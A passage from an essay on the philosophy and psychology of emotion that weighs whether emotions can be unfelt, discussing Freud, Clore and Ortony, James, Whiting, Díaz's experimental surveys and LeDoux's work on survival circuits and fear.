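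Michael's evidence comes mainly from people with alexithymia, who generally feel the bodily sensations that go with emotions but have trouble telling these sensations apart from emotions. He cites a study by Benedetta Demartini and colleagues, who found alexithymia in 34.5 per cent of patients with functional motor symptoms, a modern name for some symptoms that Freud's generation called hysterical. This fits the idea that people sometimes mistake signs of emotion for signs of illness. But alexithymia affects emotions in general, whereas repression is supposed to target particular ones. The association does not show that patients without alexithymia have repressed anything.

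Even if Michael is right about repression, his main proposal does not conflict with the feeling requirement. In his proposal, a person feels the emotion but does not know that he has it, so whether he is "aware" of it, as Freud's premise requires, depends on what "aware" means. Freud did not distinguish feeling an emotion from knowing that one has it. He took being aware of an emotion to mean that it becomes "known to consciousness", and in 1923 he dismissed the idea of a consciousness one knows nothing about as more absurd than that of an unconscious mental state. He would probably have resisted a solution that depends on people not knowing what they feel.

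Michael has a second and more radical solution. He thinks it best to identify an emotion with a creature's whole response to something, from the first activation of brain systems to any resulting experience. When a creature responds to a snake, for example, the response as a whole counts as taking the snake to be a threat. Since the response could in principle occur without affecting conscious experience, an emotion could be entirely unfelt. Michael grants that this would make little practical difference, because emotions almost always affect how people experience things. But he has not reconciled unfelt emotions with Freud's premise, since someone who believes that awareness is essential to emotion will say that the creature responded to the snake without being afraid.

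### Whether the argument needs the discharge theory

Psychoanalysts now rarely use Freud's language of mental energy. Michael explains that it was hard to apply and that critics could find nothing in the brain that corresponded to it. Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston have tried to revive it by equating Freud's "sums of excitation" with errors in the brain's predictions. Even if they succeed, that would not show that emotions are discharges.

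Freud's conclusion does not depend on the discharge theory. If awareness is essential to emotion, no emotion can be unconscious, whatever emotions are made of. The theory adds an explanation of why repression can preserve an idea but not an affect. Part of this explanation holds even without the theory. Anyone who thinks that a fit of anger is an event can agree that a fit which repression prevents does not continue unconsciously. The man who has repressed his hatred of his brother would then resemble Leonard, who on Deonna and Teroni's view is only disposed to be angry with Nina while she is away. But repression stops the man's disposition from producing any hatred.

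But even if emotions are events, and so must happen in order to exist, it does not follow that a person must feel them happening. An event can happen without anyone feeling it. Freud himself believed that people can solve difficult problems in their sleep without being conscious of doing so.

Freud's definition leaves room for unfelt affects. He said that affects are processes of discharge and that people perceive the "final manifestations" of these processes as feelings. A process might then speed up the heart and tighten the muscles but end without the person perceiving anything. Freud could reply that it becomes an affect only when the person perceives it. But then he would be relying on his original premise, which the discharge theory does not support.

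Freud's three outcomes do not cover an emotion that affects behaviour but is not felt, as the example of the man washing the dishes shows. If he is angry, his anger is more than a potential beginning, because he is already banging plates and snapping at his wife. If he is right that he feels nothing of the kind, he has not mistaken the anger's object or turned it into anxiety either. Only Freud's premise rules out this kind of unfelt emotion. Clore reaches a similar conclusion about emotions without relying on Freud's theory of discharge.

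## Clore's argument that an unfelt emotion is a contradiction

Clore defended the feeling requirement in a 1994 essay called "Why Emotions Are Never Unconscious". His argument can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A feeling is a necessary part of every emotion.
2. A feeling is a conscious experience, so nobody can have a feeling without feeling it.
3. Therefore, nobody can have an emotion without consciously feeling something.

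If both premises are true, an unfelt emotion is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and no experiment could find one. But the conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because it allows for unknown causes and unconscious appraisals, and Clore accepts both.

The second premise, that feelings are felt, is hard to dispute, and Ortony (2025) calls it a tautology in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*. A few philosophers use "feeling" more broadly and allow unconscious feelings, but if a feeling is a conscious experience, the premise is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on whether every emotion must include a feeling.

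### Feeling angry without being angry

Clore and Ortony had already argued in a 1989 article that an emotion is a whole that includes both the person's evaluation of a situation and a feeling. The feeling is therefore necessary for an emotion but not sufficient. In *Unconscious Emotion* (2004), Winkielman and Berridge also find this view in Clore's 1994 essay.

Ortony and Clore use a thought experiment to explain why a feeling is not sufficient for an emotion. Suppose electrodes in a woman's brain give her exactly the feeling that normally comes with anger, though nobody has insulted her and she does not think anyone has wronged her. They conclude that she feels angry but is not angry. Unlike someone who feels anxious in a certain room without knowing why, she has made no appraisal, even unconsciously.

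Ortony and Clore also compare emotions with diseases. The name of a disease refers to a whole condition, not to any one symptom. A person can have a fever and aching limbs without having influenza, and can likewise have the feeling of anger without being angry.

Critics can use this comparison against Clore, because people can have an infection without any symptoms. The philosopher Laura Sizer, in *What Feelings Can't Do*, uses a similar comparison to separate emotions from feelings. A heart attack damages the heart muscle, while the feeling of it prompts the person to call an ambulance. An itch, by contrast, is just how it feels. Sizer argues that emotions are more like heart attacks than itches, because emotions have effects that feelings do not.

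Clore's best reply is that he and Ortony needed the comparison only to show that a feeling is not enough for an emotion. Besides, some medical conditions do require a symptom. No doctor would diagnose chronic headaches in someone whose head never hurt, however tense his neck muscles were. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether anger can occur without being felt, as influenza can occur without symptoms, or requires a feeling, as a headache requires pain.

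The distinction between feeling angry and being angry is open to a similar challenge. If a person can feel angry without being angry, perhaps she can also be angry without feeling it. Being ignored works this way, since a guest can feel ignored at a party where everyone is attentive to him, and he can also fail to notice that everyone is ignoring him. But the electrode case shows only that a person can feel angry without being angry. The feeling may still be a necessary part of anger. Ortony and Clore's distinction is therefore compatible with unfelt anger but gives no reason to believe in it.

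The thought experiment can also be reversed. Suppose a man learns that a colleague has taken credit for his work. He believes she has wronged him, his pulse rises and he starts writing a cruel email, but electrodes block any feeling of anger. Someone who thinks emotions need not be felt will say that he is angry and the electrodes stop him from feeling it. Clore can say that he has some of the ingredients of anger but is not angry.

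Ortony makes the same argument about everyday cases. People sometimes say they did not realise they were angry until they sat down and thought about it. Ortony replies that they were not angry until then, although some elements of anger may already have been present. Similarly, he says that a man who seems obviously jealous but won't admit it may behave as a jealous person would, but is not yet jealous. On this view, the man at the sink is not angry when his wife speaks to him.

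Ortony concludes more than the feeling requirement implies. He says that emotions are states of which people are "phenomenally aware", but a person can have an experience without realising it, as Schwitzgebel thinks he did with his anger over the dishes. Someone who discovers his anger by thinking about it may have felt it all along. A defender of Clore's argument can therefore agree with people who say, as they ordinarily do in such cases, that they had been angry for some time.

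### Reasons for making feeling necessary

Ordinary usage is a weak basis for the claim that every emotion includes a feeling. People often treat "I feel angry" and "I am angry" as equivalent, but they also describe others as angry or jealous when those others deny it. Ortony considers usage too vague for science and does not rely on it. He compares his task to that of the astronomers who in 2006 set three conditions for being a planet and so excluded Pluto. He says that when he calls something a necessary condition of emotion, he is giving reasons to stipulate it, not reporting a fact about emotions.

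Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, accepts that anyone may use "emotion" to mean a conscious feeling, but denies that this establishes anything about psychology. "No one can define facts in advance," he writes. Clore's best reply is that a stipulation can be useful without being a discovery. Astronomers learned nothing new about Pluto by reclassifying it, but they had reasons for drawing the line where they did. On this reply, the value of Clore's premise depends on the reasons for it, and the premise cannot rule out a state that resembles anger in every respect except that nobody feels it.

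One possible reason comes from *Affective Coherence*, where Clore and Schnall later proposed that an emotion exists when several systems, such as thought, feeling, physiology and expression, represent the same thing as good or bad at the same time. They suggest that an emotion may be nothing but this agreement. This would explain why the woman with the electrodes is not angry, because only her feelings register an offence. It does not explain why feeling must be one of the systems that agree. The man writing the cruel email registers the offence in his thoughts, body and behaviour.

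Ortony also argues that the requirement helps distinguish emotions from wants and beliefs. At any moment people are unaware of most of what they want and believe, whereas on his view they are always aware of their emotions. But his definition also requires an emotion to be about something specific, matter to the person, be positive or negative, and be largely beyond the person's power to start or stop at will. By his own account wants are neither positive nor negative, and beliefs need not be either, so he can distinguish both from emotions without it. He can also exclude moods, because they are not about anything specific.

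The feeling requirement therefore seems to add nothing to Ortony's definition except to exclude unfelt states that meet all the other conditions, which are the states in dispute. He might answer that a state can be positive or negative only if it feels good or bad, and he does describe emotions as ways of feeling good or bad. But he also recognises what he calls undifferentiated affect, a general positive or negative state that is often inaccessible to consciousness. If that state can be negative without being felt, he needs some other reason to deny that anger can be unfelt.

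A further difficulty comes from Ortony's argument that bodily changes and facial expressions are not necessary for emotion, and that people think they are because they are common and easy to notice. He also criticises James for considering only emotions with a clear bodily disturbance, which guaranteed that the disturbance would seem essential. A critic could likewise argue that feeling seems essential because the emotions people notice in themselves are the ones they feel.

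Ortony can answer that the quiet satisfaction of solving a difficult puzzle is a convincing example of an emotion without a noticeable bodily disturbance. His opponents have no equally convincing example of an unfelt emotion. But people readily accept the puzzle example because they remember the feeling. Nobody could remember feeling an unfelt emotion, so examples that people agree on would be scarce even if such emotions were common.

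Ortony's strongest support may be the analogy with pain. He rejects "unfelt pain" as well as unfelt emotion, and pain researchers define pain as an unpleasant experience. Many people would agree that someone who feels no pain is not in pain, whatever the state of his body, but they are less likely to agree that someone who feels no anger is not angry. The analogy will therefore persuade mainly those who already accept that emotions must be felt. In the same article Ortony describes an emotion as a certain kind of feeling, which brings him closer to what Kriegel calls the old feeling theory, on which an emotion is just a feeling.

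### Feelings as information

Clore also considers feeling necessary to emotion because people learn what they value from their feelings. Clore and Schnall argue that people need this information about their own reactions because appraisals take place largely outside awareness, and a person learns the result through a feeling. For example, people deciding whom to marry or which house to buy often ask themselves how they feel about the choice.

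Clore and Schnall compare feelings with the senses. Someone who believes it is sunny stops believing it when she opens the door and finds rain. Likewise, someone who believes eating cheesecake is bad may change her mind when a slice in front of her seems good. Even the absence of a feeling can be informative. The actress Brooke Shields wrote that she felt nothing when she first held her long-awaited daughter, and took this to mean that she was shallow and worthless. The feelings she had expected came after treatment for postpartum depression. Her case also shows that people can draw false conclusions from what they feel or fail to feel.

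There is good experimental evidence that people use feelings in this way. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, describe a study by Norbert Schwarz and Clore in which people reported less satisfaction with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, unless they correctly attributed their mood to the weather. In another study, Srivastava and colleagues made people angry and then offered them either a fair share of ten dollars or only one dollar. Participants turned down fewer offers if the researchers had warned them that their anger came from the earlier task.

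Zhang and Winkielman point out that these results are hard to explain if moods merely bring gloomy or hostile ideas to mind, because learning where a mood came from would not remove the ideas. The participants seem to have treated their feelings as evidence and set them aside when they learned the feelings were irrelevant.

These studies show that feelings inform people, but not that only feelings could do so. On Clore's account, a feeling makes the result of an unconscious appraisal available for judgment and choice. This availability is access consciousness, which Block thinks can occur without phenomenal consciousness. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that theories of feelings as information closely resemble global workspace theories, in which conscious representations bring separate brain systems together. If Block is right, a woman might know through an unfelt state that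 someone had wronged her. Clore could reply that he is describing human emotions, and that human beings, as far as anyone knows, get this information by feeling it.

Some of the evidence that Clore and Schnall present leaves room for doubt even about human beings. In five experiments, people unscrambled sentences containing happy or sad ideas and then read a story with happy and sad events, such as getting a bicycle or losing a dog. The researchers also played them happy or sad music, had them tense the muscles used in smiling or frowning, or had them pull up or push down gently on a desk. In every experiment, people remembered the story better when the music, expression or movement matched the ideas in the sentences. Clore and Schnall take this as evidence that bodily experiences can confirm or contradict a person's thoughts. But pulling up on a desk does not feel much like joy, so this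 kind of cue may have its effect without an emotional feeling.

Even if only feelings could inform people, it would not follow that every emotion is felt, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery is still a smoke alarm although it cannot warn anyone. Clore's best answer is that felt and unfelt reactions influence people differently. A person who learns that the rain has lowered her mood can discount the mood, which she could not do with a reaction she did not feel. Winkielman and Berridge rely on the same difference when they argue for unfelt reactions, citing an experiment in which unseen faces affected people's preferences despite a warning to disregard their feelings. The difference gives Clore a substantive reason to distinguish felt from unfelt reactions, but his opponents can accept the distinction and still count both as emotions.

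### Objections to research on unconscious affect

In 2005 Clore, Justin Storbeck, Michael Robinson and David Centerbar published "Seven Sins in the Study of Unconscious Affect", which challenged seven assumptions common in the field. According to Barrett and colleagues, the first is that emotions themselves can be unconscious, a claim Clore had already denied in 1994.

Three of the other objections concern how far emotion is independent of thought. The authors reject the idea that "real" emotion happens beneath the brain's cortex and that the cortex only regulates it afterwards. They think the fast route to the amygdala that LeDoux discovered has little influence on human emotion. They also deny that the amygdala alone can trigger an emotion, because the brain must first identify what a person is looking at. More generally, they hold that judging whether something is good or bad is a special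 case of working out what it means, so people do not evaluate things before understanding them. Storbeck and Clore (2007) develop this case at greater length in *On the interdependence of cognition and emotion*.

If they are right, a quick response in the amygdala is poor evidence of fear. Barrett and colleagues consider this disagreement largely one of emphasis, since the amygdala could be necessary for such responses without being sufficient. These objections do not directly support the feeling requirement. The brain can unconsciously work out what something means, so an emotion could depend on this process and still be unfelt.

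Another objection is to the assumption that movements such as bending the arm have fixed effects on affect. Clore and Schnall describe an experiment in which Centerbar and Clore had people press up or down on a table while looking at Chinese characters. People came to like a character more when the movement suited their existing attitude to it. Pushing down, a movement associated with avoidance, could therefore make a mildly unappealing character slightly more likeable. "Seven Sins" also argues that critics misread appraisal theories as accounts of how the mind produces emotions step by step, when the theories describe which emotions people feel in which situations.

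The remaining objection concerns whether feelings cause emotional behaviour. Clore and his co-authors accept that unconscious affect can influence behaviour directly, and they say that feelings serve to keep a person's explicit judgments consistent with that affect. Clore therefore has to argue that an unfelt state which guides behaviour is affect and not emotion, because he cannot argue that a state must be felt to guide behaviour.

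Ortony uses this distinction against Winkielman and Berridge's claim that unseen faces caused unconscious emotions. He accepts that the faces had an effect, but thinks undifferentiated affect explains it more simply, and he objects that nothing shows participants "actually experienced any specific emotions". He has a fair point about specificity, since Winkielman and Berridge acknowledge that their studies dealt only with liking and disliking, and they call for research on whether unseen expressions of fear, anger, disgust and sadness produce different reactions. But the lack of experience cannot count against them, because they claim that the emotion was unfelt. If researchers did find an unfelt reaction as specific as anger, Ortony and Clore could no longer call it undifferentiated, and their only ground for denying that it was anger would be that nobody felt it.

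## The claim that an emotion is nothing over and above its feeling

Clore treats a feeling as one necessary part of an emotion. A stronger view is that an emotion consists entirely of its feeling, so nothing of anger remains once the feeling has gone. If so, unfelt anger is impossible because of what anger is, not just because of how someone defines the word. William James argued for a version of this view in 1884, and Whiting defends a more general version with a different argument.

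### James's subtraction argument

James asks his readers to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms. For rage, they must take away the turmoil in the chest, the flushed face, the flared nostrils, the clenched teeth and the impulse to vigorous action, and imagine "limp muscles, calm breathing, and a placid face" instead. James says he cannot imagine rage this way. He finds only a "cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" left, such as the bare thought that someone has behaved badly.

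Díaz, in *Experimental Philosophy of Emotion*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. When someone has no feelings of bodily changes, she has no emotion.
2. The best explanation of this is that emotions are feelings of bodily changes.
3. Therefore, emotions are feelings of bodily changes.

If premise 1 were true, no emotion could be unfelt. But James's thought experiment is weak evidence for it, because it starts from an emotion the person already feels. He subtracts the bodily feelings from "our consciousness of" the emotion, so at most he discovers what the experience of rage is made of. To show that rage cannot occur without the experience, he would have to remove only the feelings. Instead he imagines a person with limp muscles and calm breathing, who lacks the bodily changes as well as the feelings of them. The man washing the dishes has a flushed face and a set jaw, and James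 gives no reason to think that such a man cannot be angry.

This is why people on both sides of the dispute can use the argument. In *Emotions and the body*, Díaz finds the argument in the work of Deonna and Teroni, who think emotions must be felt, and of Prinz, who does not. Prinz can agree that the experience of fear consists of feeling one's body change, and add that the body can change and the brain can register the change without any experience.

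Other philosophers try the thought experiment and get a different result. Martha Nussbaum writes that learning her pulse had never risen above sixty while she was grieving would give her no reason to doubt that she had really grieved. Peter Goldie thinks it rather obvious that an emotional experience does not need the bodily feelings that usually come with it. Both disagree with James about bodily feelings, but one could accept their views and still hold that grief must feel like something.

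James knew that a person who had lost all bodily sensation would provide a better test, but such people are extremely rare. People with spinal cord injuries come closest, since they lose bodily sensation to varying degrees. George Hohmann interviewed some of them in 1966 and found that they reported weaker emotions than before, especially if the injury was severe or high on the spine. In 2002, Pilar Cobos and colleagues found no such decline, even in patients with complete injuries at the neck. Defenders of James reply that some bodily sensation always survives, or that the brain can simulate what is missing. Because these studies concern emotions that patients said they experienced, they are evidence about whether emotional experience has to be bodily, not about whether emotions have to be experienced.

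### Whiting's comparison with bruises

Whiting's view does not depend on James's claim about the body. He distinguishes two ways an emotion might be related to its feeling. An emotion might have its feeling in the way a bruise has its soreness. The bruise is damaged tissue, which is still there when the person is asleep, and fear might similarly be a state of bodily arousal that usually feels a certain way. On the view Whiting prefers, which he calls the constitution view, fear is just its edgy, unpleasant feel, and there is no further thing that has the feel.

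In his main argument for this view, Whiting asks readers to attend to their fear the next time they are afraid, and then to attend to how it feels. He expects that their attention will not move, because the fear and its feel are the same thing. With a bruise, he says, people can tell the injury from the soreness. He concludes that an emotion and its feeling are the same thing. If so, an unfelt fear is a contradiction, because it would have to both consist of a feeling and lack it.

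Whiting also appeals to how people talk. They call emotions feelings, and they describe emotions as conscious but never describe bruises that way, although bruises also feel a certain way. He suggests that to call something conscious is to say that consciousness is built into it. But people also speak of conscious beliefs and desires, and few philosophers infer that all beliefs and desires must be conscious.

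Whiting argues that if fear is just its feel, as the constitution view holds, it cannot be a state of the brain or the body, even though it depends on them. A brain state has an atomic structure that nobody could discover by feeling it, whereas he thinks an edgy feel has no hidden parts. Someone who is confident that fear is a brain state can use the same argument to conclude that fear is more than its feel. Whiting also suspects that emotions are raw sensations that are not about anything, and that when a dog frightens someone, only the accompanying thoughts are about the dog. He therefore seems committed to saying that the woman whose electrodes give her exactly the feeling of anger is angry, which Ortony and Clore deny.

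### What attending to an emotion can reveal

People can carry out Whiting's exercise only on emotions that they feel. If there were unfelt fears, nobody would find one by attending to their experience, so the exercise would have the same result whether or not unfelt fears existed. Whiting could reply with his earlier argument that anger should not be two different kinds of thing. If felt anger is nothing but a feeling, then an unfelt state must be something else, however much it makes a person behave as if angry. This reply works only if felt anger is in fact nothing but a feeling.

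The fact that attention does not shift is poor evidence that an emotion is nothing over and above its feeling. Someone who attends to a stomach cramp, and then to how it feels, may also find that their attention stays where it was. Yet the muscle is contracting, and could go on contracting if a drug removed the pain. A bruise seems different partly because people can see it as well as feel it. When someone can detect a condition in themselves only by feeling it, they may be unable to tell the condition from the feeling even if the two are distinct. Whiting could answer that "cramp" sometimes just means the pain, and that the person is attending to the pain, but "fear" might be ambiguous in the same way.

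Whiting acknowledges that introspection may be unable to establish deep truths about what emotions are, and cites Schwitzgebel, who doubts that it can. The philosophers Whiting surveys disagree about what emotions feel like. Some say that feeling afraid is like perceiving danger, others that it is like wanting to run away, and others that it is a bodily sensation or a mixture of all these. If people could tell what fear is from how it feels, one would expect less disagreement.

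Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) took a more systematic approach by sampling people's experiences. They found that feelings sometimes include bodily sensations and sometimes do not, which counts against James. They also found that people often had no feelings, or feelings too faint for the method to detect, sometimes when their behaviour suggested an emotion. They describe these as cases of emotion without feeling, and speculate that experiencing feelings is a skill.

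Whiting would probably say that the feelings were there but faint, since he gives a similar answer to experiments in which people report no emotion. He can say this and still trust his own exercise, because people may be reliable about a strong feeling they are attending to and miss a weak one. But he could not then use introspection to show that a feeling was present in these cases, and would have to infer it from the premise that every emotion has one. Whiting is cautious, saying that his arguments are likely to need developing and that his "money is on" there being no unconscious emotions.

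### Asking people to subtract their bodily feelings

James claimed that most people, when asked, agree with him about the result of his thought experiment. Díaz tested this on 218 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He excluded those who did not finish or failed a check question, which left 189. Each person wrote down a situation that was really dangerous, offensive or sad, imagined facing it, and rated whether they would be afraid, angry or sad, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). They then imagined the same situation without the bodily feelings that James lists, and answered again.

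The average rating fell from 3.76 to 3.09, but 146 of the 189 people (77 per cent) said that they would probably or definitely still have the emotion. Díaz also measured how readily people reflect before answering and how much attention they pay to their bodies, but neither predicted their answers. When he asked for reasons, 31 of the 43 people who said the emotion would be gone mentioned that it required a physical reaction. Those who said it would remain most often said that the situation was still bad or that emotion is mental. One wrote that without any physical sign "you're still mentally and psychologically afraid".

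In a second study, Díaz tried to produce real emotions by having people spend at least two minutes recalling and describing an event that had made them extremely afraid, angry or sad. The 73 people in the final sample rated their current emotion from 0 to 6, then imagined feeling no bodily changes and rated whether they would still be in that state. The average fell from 4.05 to 3.45, and 93.5 per cent still gave a rating above zero. That percentage overstates the result, because it counts a rating of 1 out of 6 as keeping the emotion. But 11 people had already reported an emotion with no bodily changes before Díaz asked them to imagine anything.

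These results are evidence against James's claim that most people share his intuition, but not against the feeling requirement, because Díaz asked people to imagine losing only their bodily feelings. Someone who expects to be "mentally" afraid may well expect that fear to feel like something. Díaz suggests that emotional feelings can persist without bodily ones, which a defender of the feeling requirement can accept.

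### Which features people require before they call something an emotion

Asking people what emotions are typically like is a poor way to learn what they think an emotion must have. Pens are typically plastic, but people still count a metal pen as a pen. In *What do people think is an emotion?*, Díaz therefore wrote short stories in which he could add or remove features one at a time. In one, you leave for work and notice something in the street. Depending on the version, you either see the situation as dangerous or don't see it as good or bad, you either feel your body trembling or feel no bodily changes, and you either feel the urge to escape or feel no urge to act. Other stories covered anger, disgust, sadness and joy. Readers rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that "you are afraid", or the matching statement for the other emotions.

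In all four studies, the evaluation of the situation explained more of the variation in people's ratings than any other feature. The table gives each feature's share. In the last two studies, Díaz combined the bodily changes and the urge into one feature, for example feeling one's body poised to get away.

| Study | People in final sample | Evaluation | Bodily changes | Urge to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
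| 1 | 204 | 27% | 7% | 5% |
| 2, a replication planned and registered in advance | 339 | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 214 | 37% | 9% (combined) | 9% (combined) |
| 4, with the evaluation mentioned last | 268 | 44% | 8% (combined) | 8% (combined) |

In the second study, no single feature seemed to be necessary, since most people attributed the emotion when any one of the three was missing. When the story described someone who made the evaluation but felt no bodily changes and no urge to do anything, 63 per cent still called that person afraid, though this was not significantly more than half. The story also did not say that the person felt no fear, so readers could assume that the person felt it.

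Readers do make such assumptions. Díaz excluded 99 of the 303 people in the first study, mostly because they said a feature was present when the story had explicitly denied it. Among people who attributed an emotion on the basis of bodily changes alone, 68 per cent wrongly said that the person in the story had also evaluated the situation. Only 27 per cent made the opposite mistake of adding bodily changes to an evaluation. Díaz takes the difference as a sign that people think bodily changes in emotion depend on evaluations. The errors are also a reason for caution about thought experiments such as James's, because people told to leave something out may put it back without realising. All the participants were in the United States, and speakers of other languages may associate emotions with the body less than English speakers do.

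Matthias Siemer obtained a similar result in 2008 by a different method. He described people who had certain evaluations and behaved emotionally, then asked participants whether these people would still feel the emotion if either the evaluation or the behaviour were missing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 1.99 without the evaluation and 3.96 without the behaviour. Because he asked whether the person would still "feel" the emotion, his study cannot show whether people accept that an emotion can exist without being felt.

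### What ordinary usage can settle

To test the feeling requirement directly, a researcher would describe someone who believes he has been wronged, is tense and wants to retaliate, but has no feeling of anger, and ask people whether he is angry. Díaz's stories do not test it this way. In the survey that most favours the requirement, reported by Jaak Panksepp in 2000, people ranked feelings as the most important feature of emotion. Díaz objects that people may not give a feature the same importance when they decide whether someone has an emotion.

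Other work suggests that people's concepts are looser than the requirement implies. Reuter and Díaz (2019), in *Distinguishing the Phenomenal from the Cognitive*, argue that people distinguish feeling angry from being angry. Clore makes the same distinction, so this alone does not refute the requirement. His opponents need evidence that people accept that someone can be angry without feeling it. People do seem to accept the corresponding claim about pain. Reuter and Sytsma (2018), in *Unfelt pain*, found that people without philosophical training tend to think unfelt pains are possible and even quite common, which weakens the analogy with pain on which Ortony relies.

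Evidence of this kind can show whether the feeling requirement is part of what people ordinarily mean by "anger" or "fear". If most competent speakers describe a man as angry while accepting that he feels nothing, then "unfelt anger" is not a contradiction in ordinary English the way "married bachelor" is, and Whiting's appeal to the ordinary concept of emotion would be much weaker. His argument from introspection would be unaffected, because people can be wrong about the nature of something they talk about every day, as English speakers were when they commonly called whales fish.

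Usage also cannot show whether anyone has ever been in an unfelt state that works like anger. Díaz thinks researchers should still take usage seriously, because a theory that ignores what people call anger may turn out to be about something else. Kurth (2018), in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?*, objects on related grounds to theories on which an emotion arises when someone applies an everyday emotion concept to a felt state. He argues that these theories give felt experience and everyday concepts too large a role, and so count the wrong states as emotions. But a scientific theory need not preserve everything in ordinary usage. Díaz and Reuter found that how willing people are to attribute an emotion to someone depends partly on whether that person's reaction suits the situation. A psychologist trying to explain inappropriate anger would have good reason to drop that condition.

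The surveys also affect how researchers should interpret what people say about their own emotions. If people decide whether they are angry mainly by considering whether they have been wronged, "I'm not angry" may not be a report about feelings. The man at the sink may mean that his wife hasn't wronged him, and he could say so sincerely while feeling very irritable.

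## LeDoux's case for reserving emotion words for conscious experience

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux also appeals to the ordinary meaning of emotion words, but for a practical reason. He argues that because people hear "fear" as the name of an experience, scientists who use it for anything else mislead their readers and often themselves. He did this himself for many years, and in the 1990s wrote about fear that nobody feels, but he now uses the word only for the conscious experience.

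### From implicit fear to survival circuits

LeDoux began studying emotion in rats in the mid-1980s. He recalls in *Feelings* (LeDoux, 2015) that researchers at the time tended to take one of two approaches. Some treated an emotion as a brain state that connects a stimulus with a response, and ignored feelings. Others followed Charles Darwin in taking an animal's behaviour as evidence of feelings, which they could not easily verify. LeDoux tried to avoid both problems by treating emotions as non-conscious brain states and feelings as conscious experiences that arise from them. He could then study fear in rats without settling whether they felt anything.

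LeDoux popularised this approach in *The Emotional Brain* (1996). According to the book, a feeling arises when the brain's system for awareness gains access to what its unconscious systems are doing. The same system makes people aware of a red apple and of being afraid, and only the inputs differ. He borrowed two terms from memory research to distinguish implicit fear circuits, which produce defensive responses, from explicit ones, which produce the experience of fear. In these terms, a person could have implicit fear without feeling afraid, which would be an unfelt emotion.

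In 2012 LeDoux proposed renaming the implicit fear circuit the "defensive survival circuit". In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) wrote that calling it the "fear system" had been a mistake. He also stopped distinguishing emotion from feeling, and now uses the two words interchangeably, as people do in everyday speech.

LeDoux told Horgan (2026), in an interview for *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, that his later position was "not actually that new for me except for the terminology". This is true of his main claim about the brain, since he has always held that one set of circuits controls defensive behaviour and another produces the feeling. But the new terminology reverses his answer to whether fear can be unfelt. The philosopher Raamy Majeed also points out in *The New LeDoux* that LeDoux sometimes does more than recommend how to use emotion words. In a 2018 article with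 Stefan Hofmann, LeDoux called the feeling "the essence of an emotion", which is a claim about what emotions are.

### How the brain responds to a threat

Most of what researchers know about these circuits comes from experiments in which they play a rat a tone and give it a mild electric shock. The rat soon freezes at the tone alone, and its heart rate and blood pressure change. LeDoux traces this learning to the amygdala. Signals from the tone and the shock meet in its lateral nucleus, where the tone at first activates cells weakly and the shock activates the same cells strongly. When the two coincide, the connections that carry the tone's signal grow stronger. The tone alone can then trigger activity that spreads to the amygdala's central nucleus, whose outputs produce the freezing and the bodily changes. LeDoux argues that this fully explains the rat's responses without a feeling of fear.

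LeDoux believes that people have a similar circuit, along with other survival circuits for managing energy, fluids, body temperature and reproduction. Every living thing has to deal with these needs, including the bacteria in the human gut. Because the roots of such behaviour are so old, he concludes that "emotion" is not a sensible name for it in any organism. The example of bacteria shows that responding to danger is not enough for fear. But a definition of fear could require more than that without requiring a feeling. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, for example, defines emotions by their functions.

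LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, give several kinds of evidence that defensive responses and felt fear depend on different circuits. One is that people's reports of fear correlate poorly with their behaviour and physiology. They argue that the correlation should be strong if a single circuit produced all three. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because errors in people's reports would also weaken the correlation.

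Subliminal pictures of threats provide a second kind of evidence. They make the amygdala more active and produce bodily responses, although participants do not report fear. In one study, participants reported none even though the researchers had told them to examine their feelings. Patients with blindsight respond similarly to threats in the blind part of their visual field. However, unseen threats can sometimes affect how people feel. Öhman and Soares's participants said they felt more negative and more aroused after unseen pictures of snakes and spiders.

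Evidence in the other direction comes from patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, who lack normal bodily responses to threats but can still feel fear and panic. LeDoux also cites conditioning experiments. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for conscious memory, learn to respond to the threat but cannot remember the training, while those with damage to the amygdala remember the training but do not acquire the response. This shows that conscious memory and conditioned responses can occur without each other, though it does not directly concern feelings.

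The findings are good evidence that a response in the amygdala is neither necessary nor sufficient for reported fear, but they do not show that it is wrong to call that response fear. People who respond to an unseen threat and report no fear have implicit fear without explicit fear in LeDoux's 1996 vocabulary, and a defensive response without fear in his later vocabulary.

### Feeling afraid as a way of representing oneself

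LeDoux and Brown explain felt fear with a modified higher-order theory of consciousness. According to the standard version, which they associate with the philosopher David Rosenthal, a person consciously sees a snake only if her brain represents the snake and also represents that first representation. Block, by contrast, thinks the first representation can be conscious without the second.

LeDoux and Brown add another level of representation. They propose that the brain first forms a non-conscious higher-order representation, which can draw on memory as well as the senses, and that a person has an experience when the brain represents that first representation. As evidence, they cite Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with damaged sight have visual hallucinations. In rare cases, patients have vivid hallucinations despite severe damage to the visual cortex, so their experience seems richer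 than anything their visual cortex could represent.

Their main example is someone who finds a snake at her feet:

1. Her visual cortex represents the snake.
2. Her brain combines this with what she knows about snakes and the harm they do. She is not yet conscious of the result.
3. Her brain represents this combination in turn, and she becomes aware that something dangerous is happening.
4. If the combination also includes information about herself, she becomes aware that she is the one in danger.

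The fourth step is necessary for an emotion but not sufficient, since a person can be aware that she is looking at a pencil without feeling any emotion about it. The experience usually becomes emotional when the survival circuit is also active. While the cortex processes the snake, the amygdala triggers freezing and a racing heart, activates arousal systems that release chemicals affecting much of the brain, and helps direct attention. She may notice some of these changes and match them to her "fear schema", the knowledge of fear she has built up since childhood, and the resulting experience is fear.

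The survival circuit influences the conscious experience of fear but is not essential to it. People can fear starving or freezing to death, which involves other survival circuits, and LeDoux and Brown suggest that dread of eventual death may involve none at all. They also suggest that when electrical stimulation of the amygdala makes people report fear, it may do so by producing an unpleasant state of arousal that people then interpret as fear. This would fit the vagueness of their reports.

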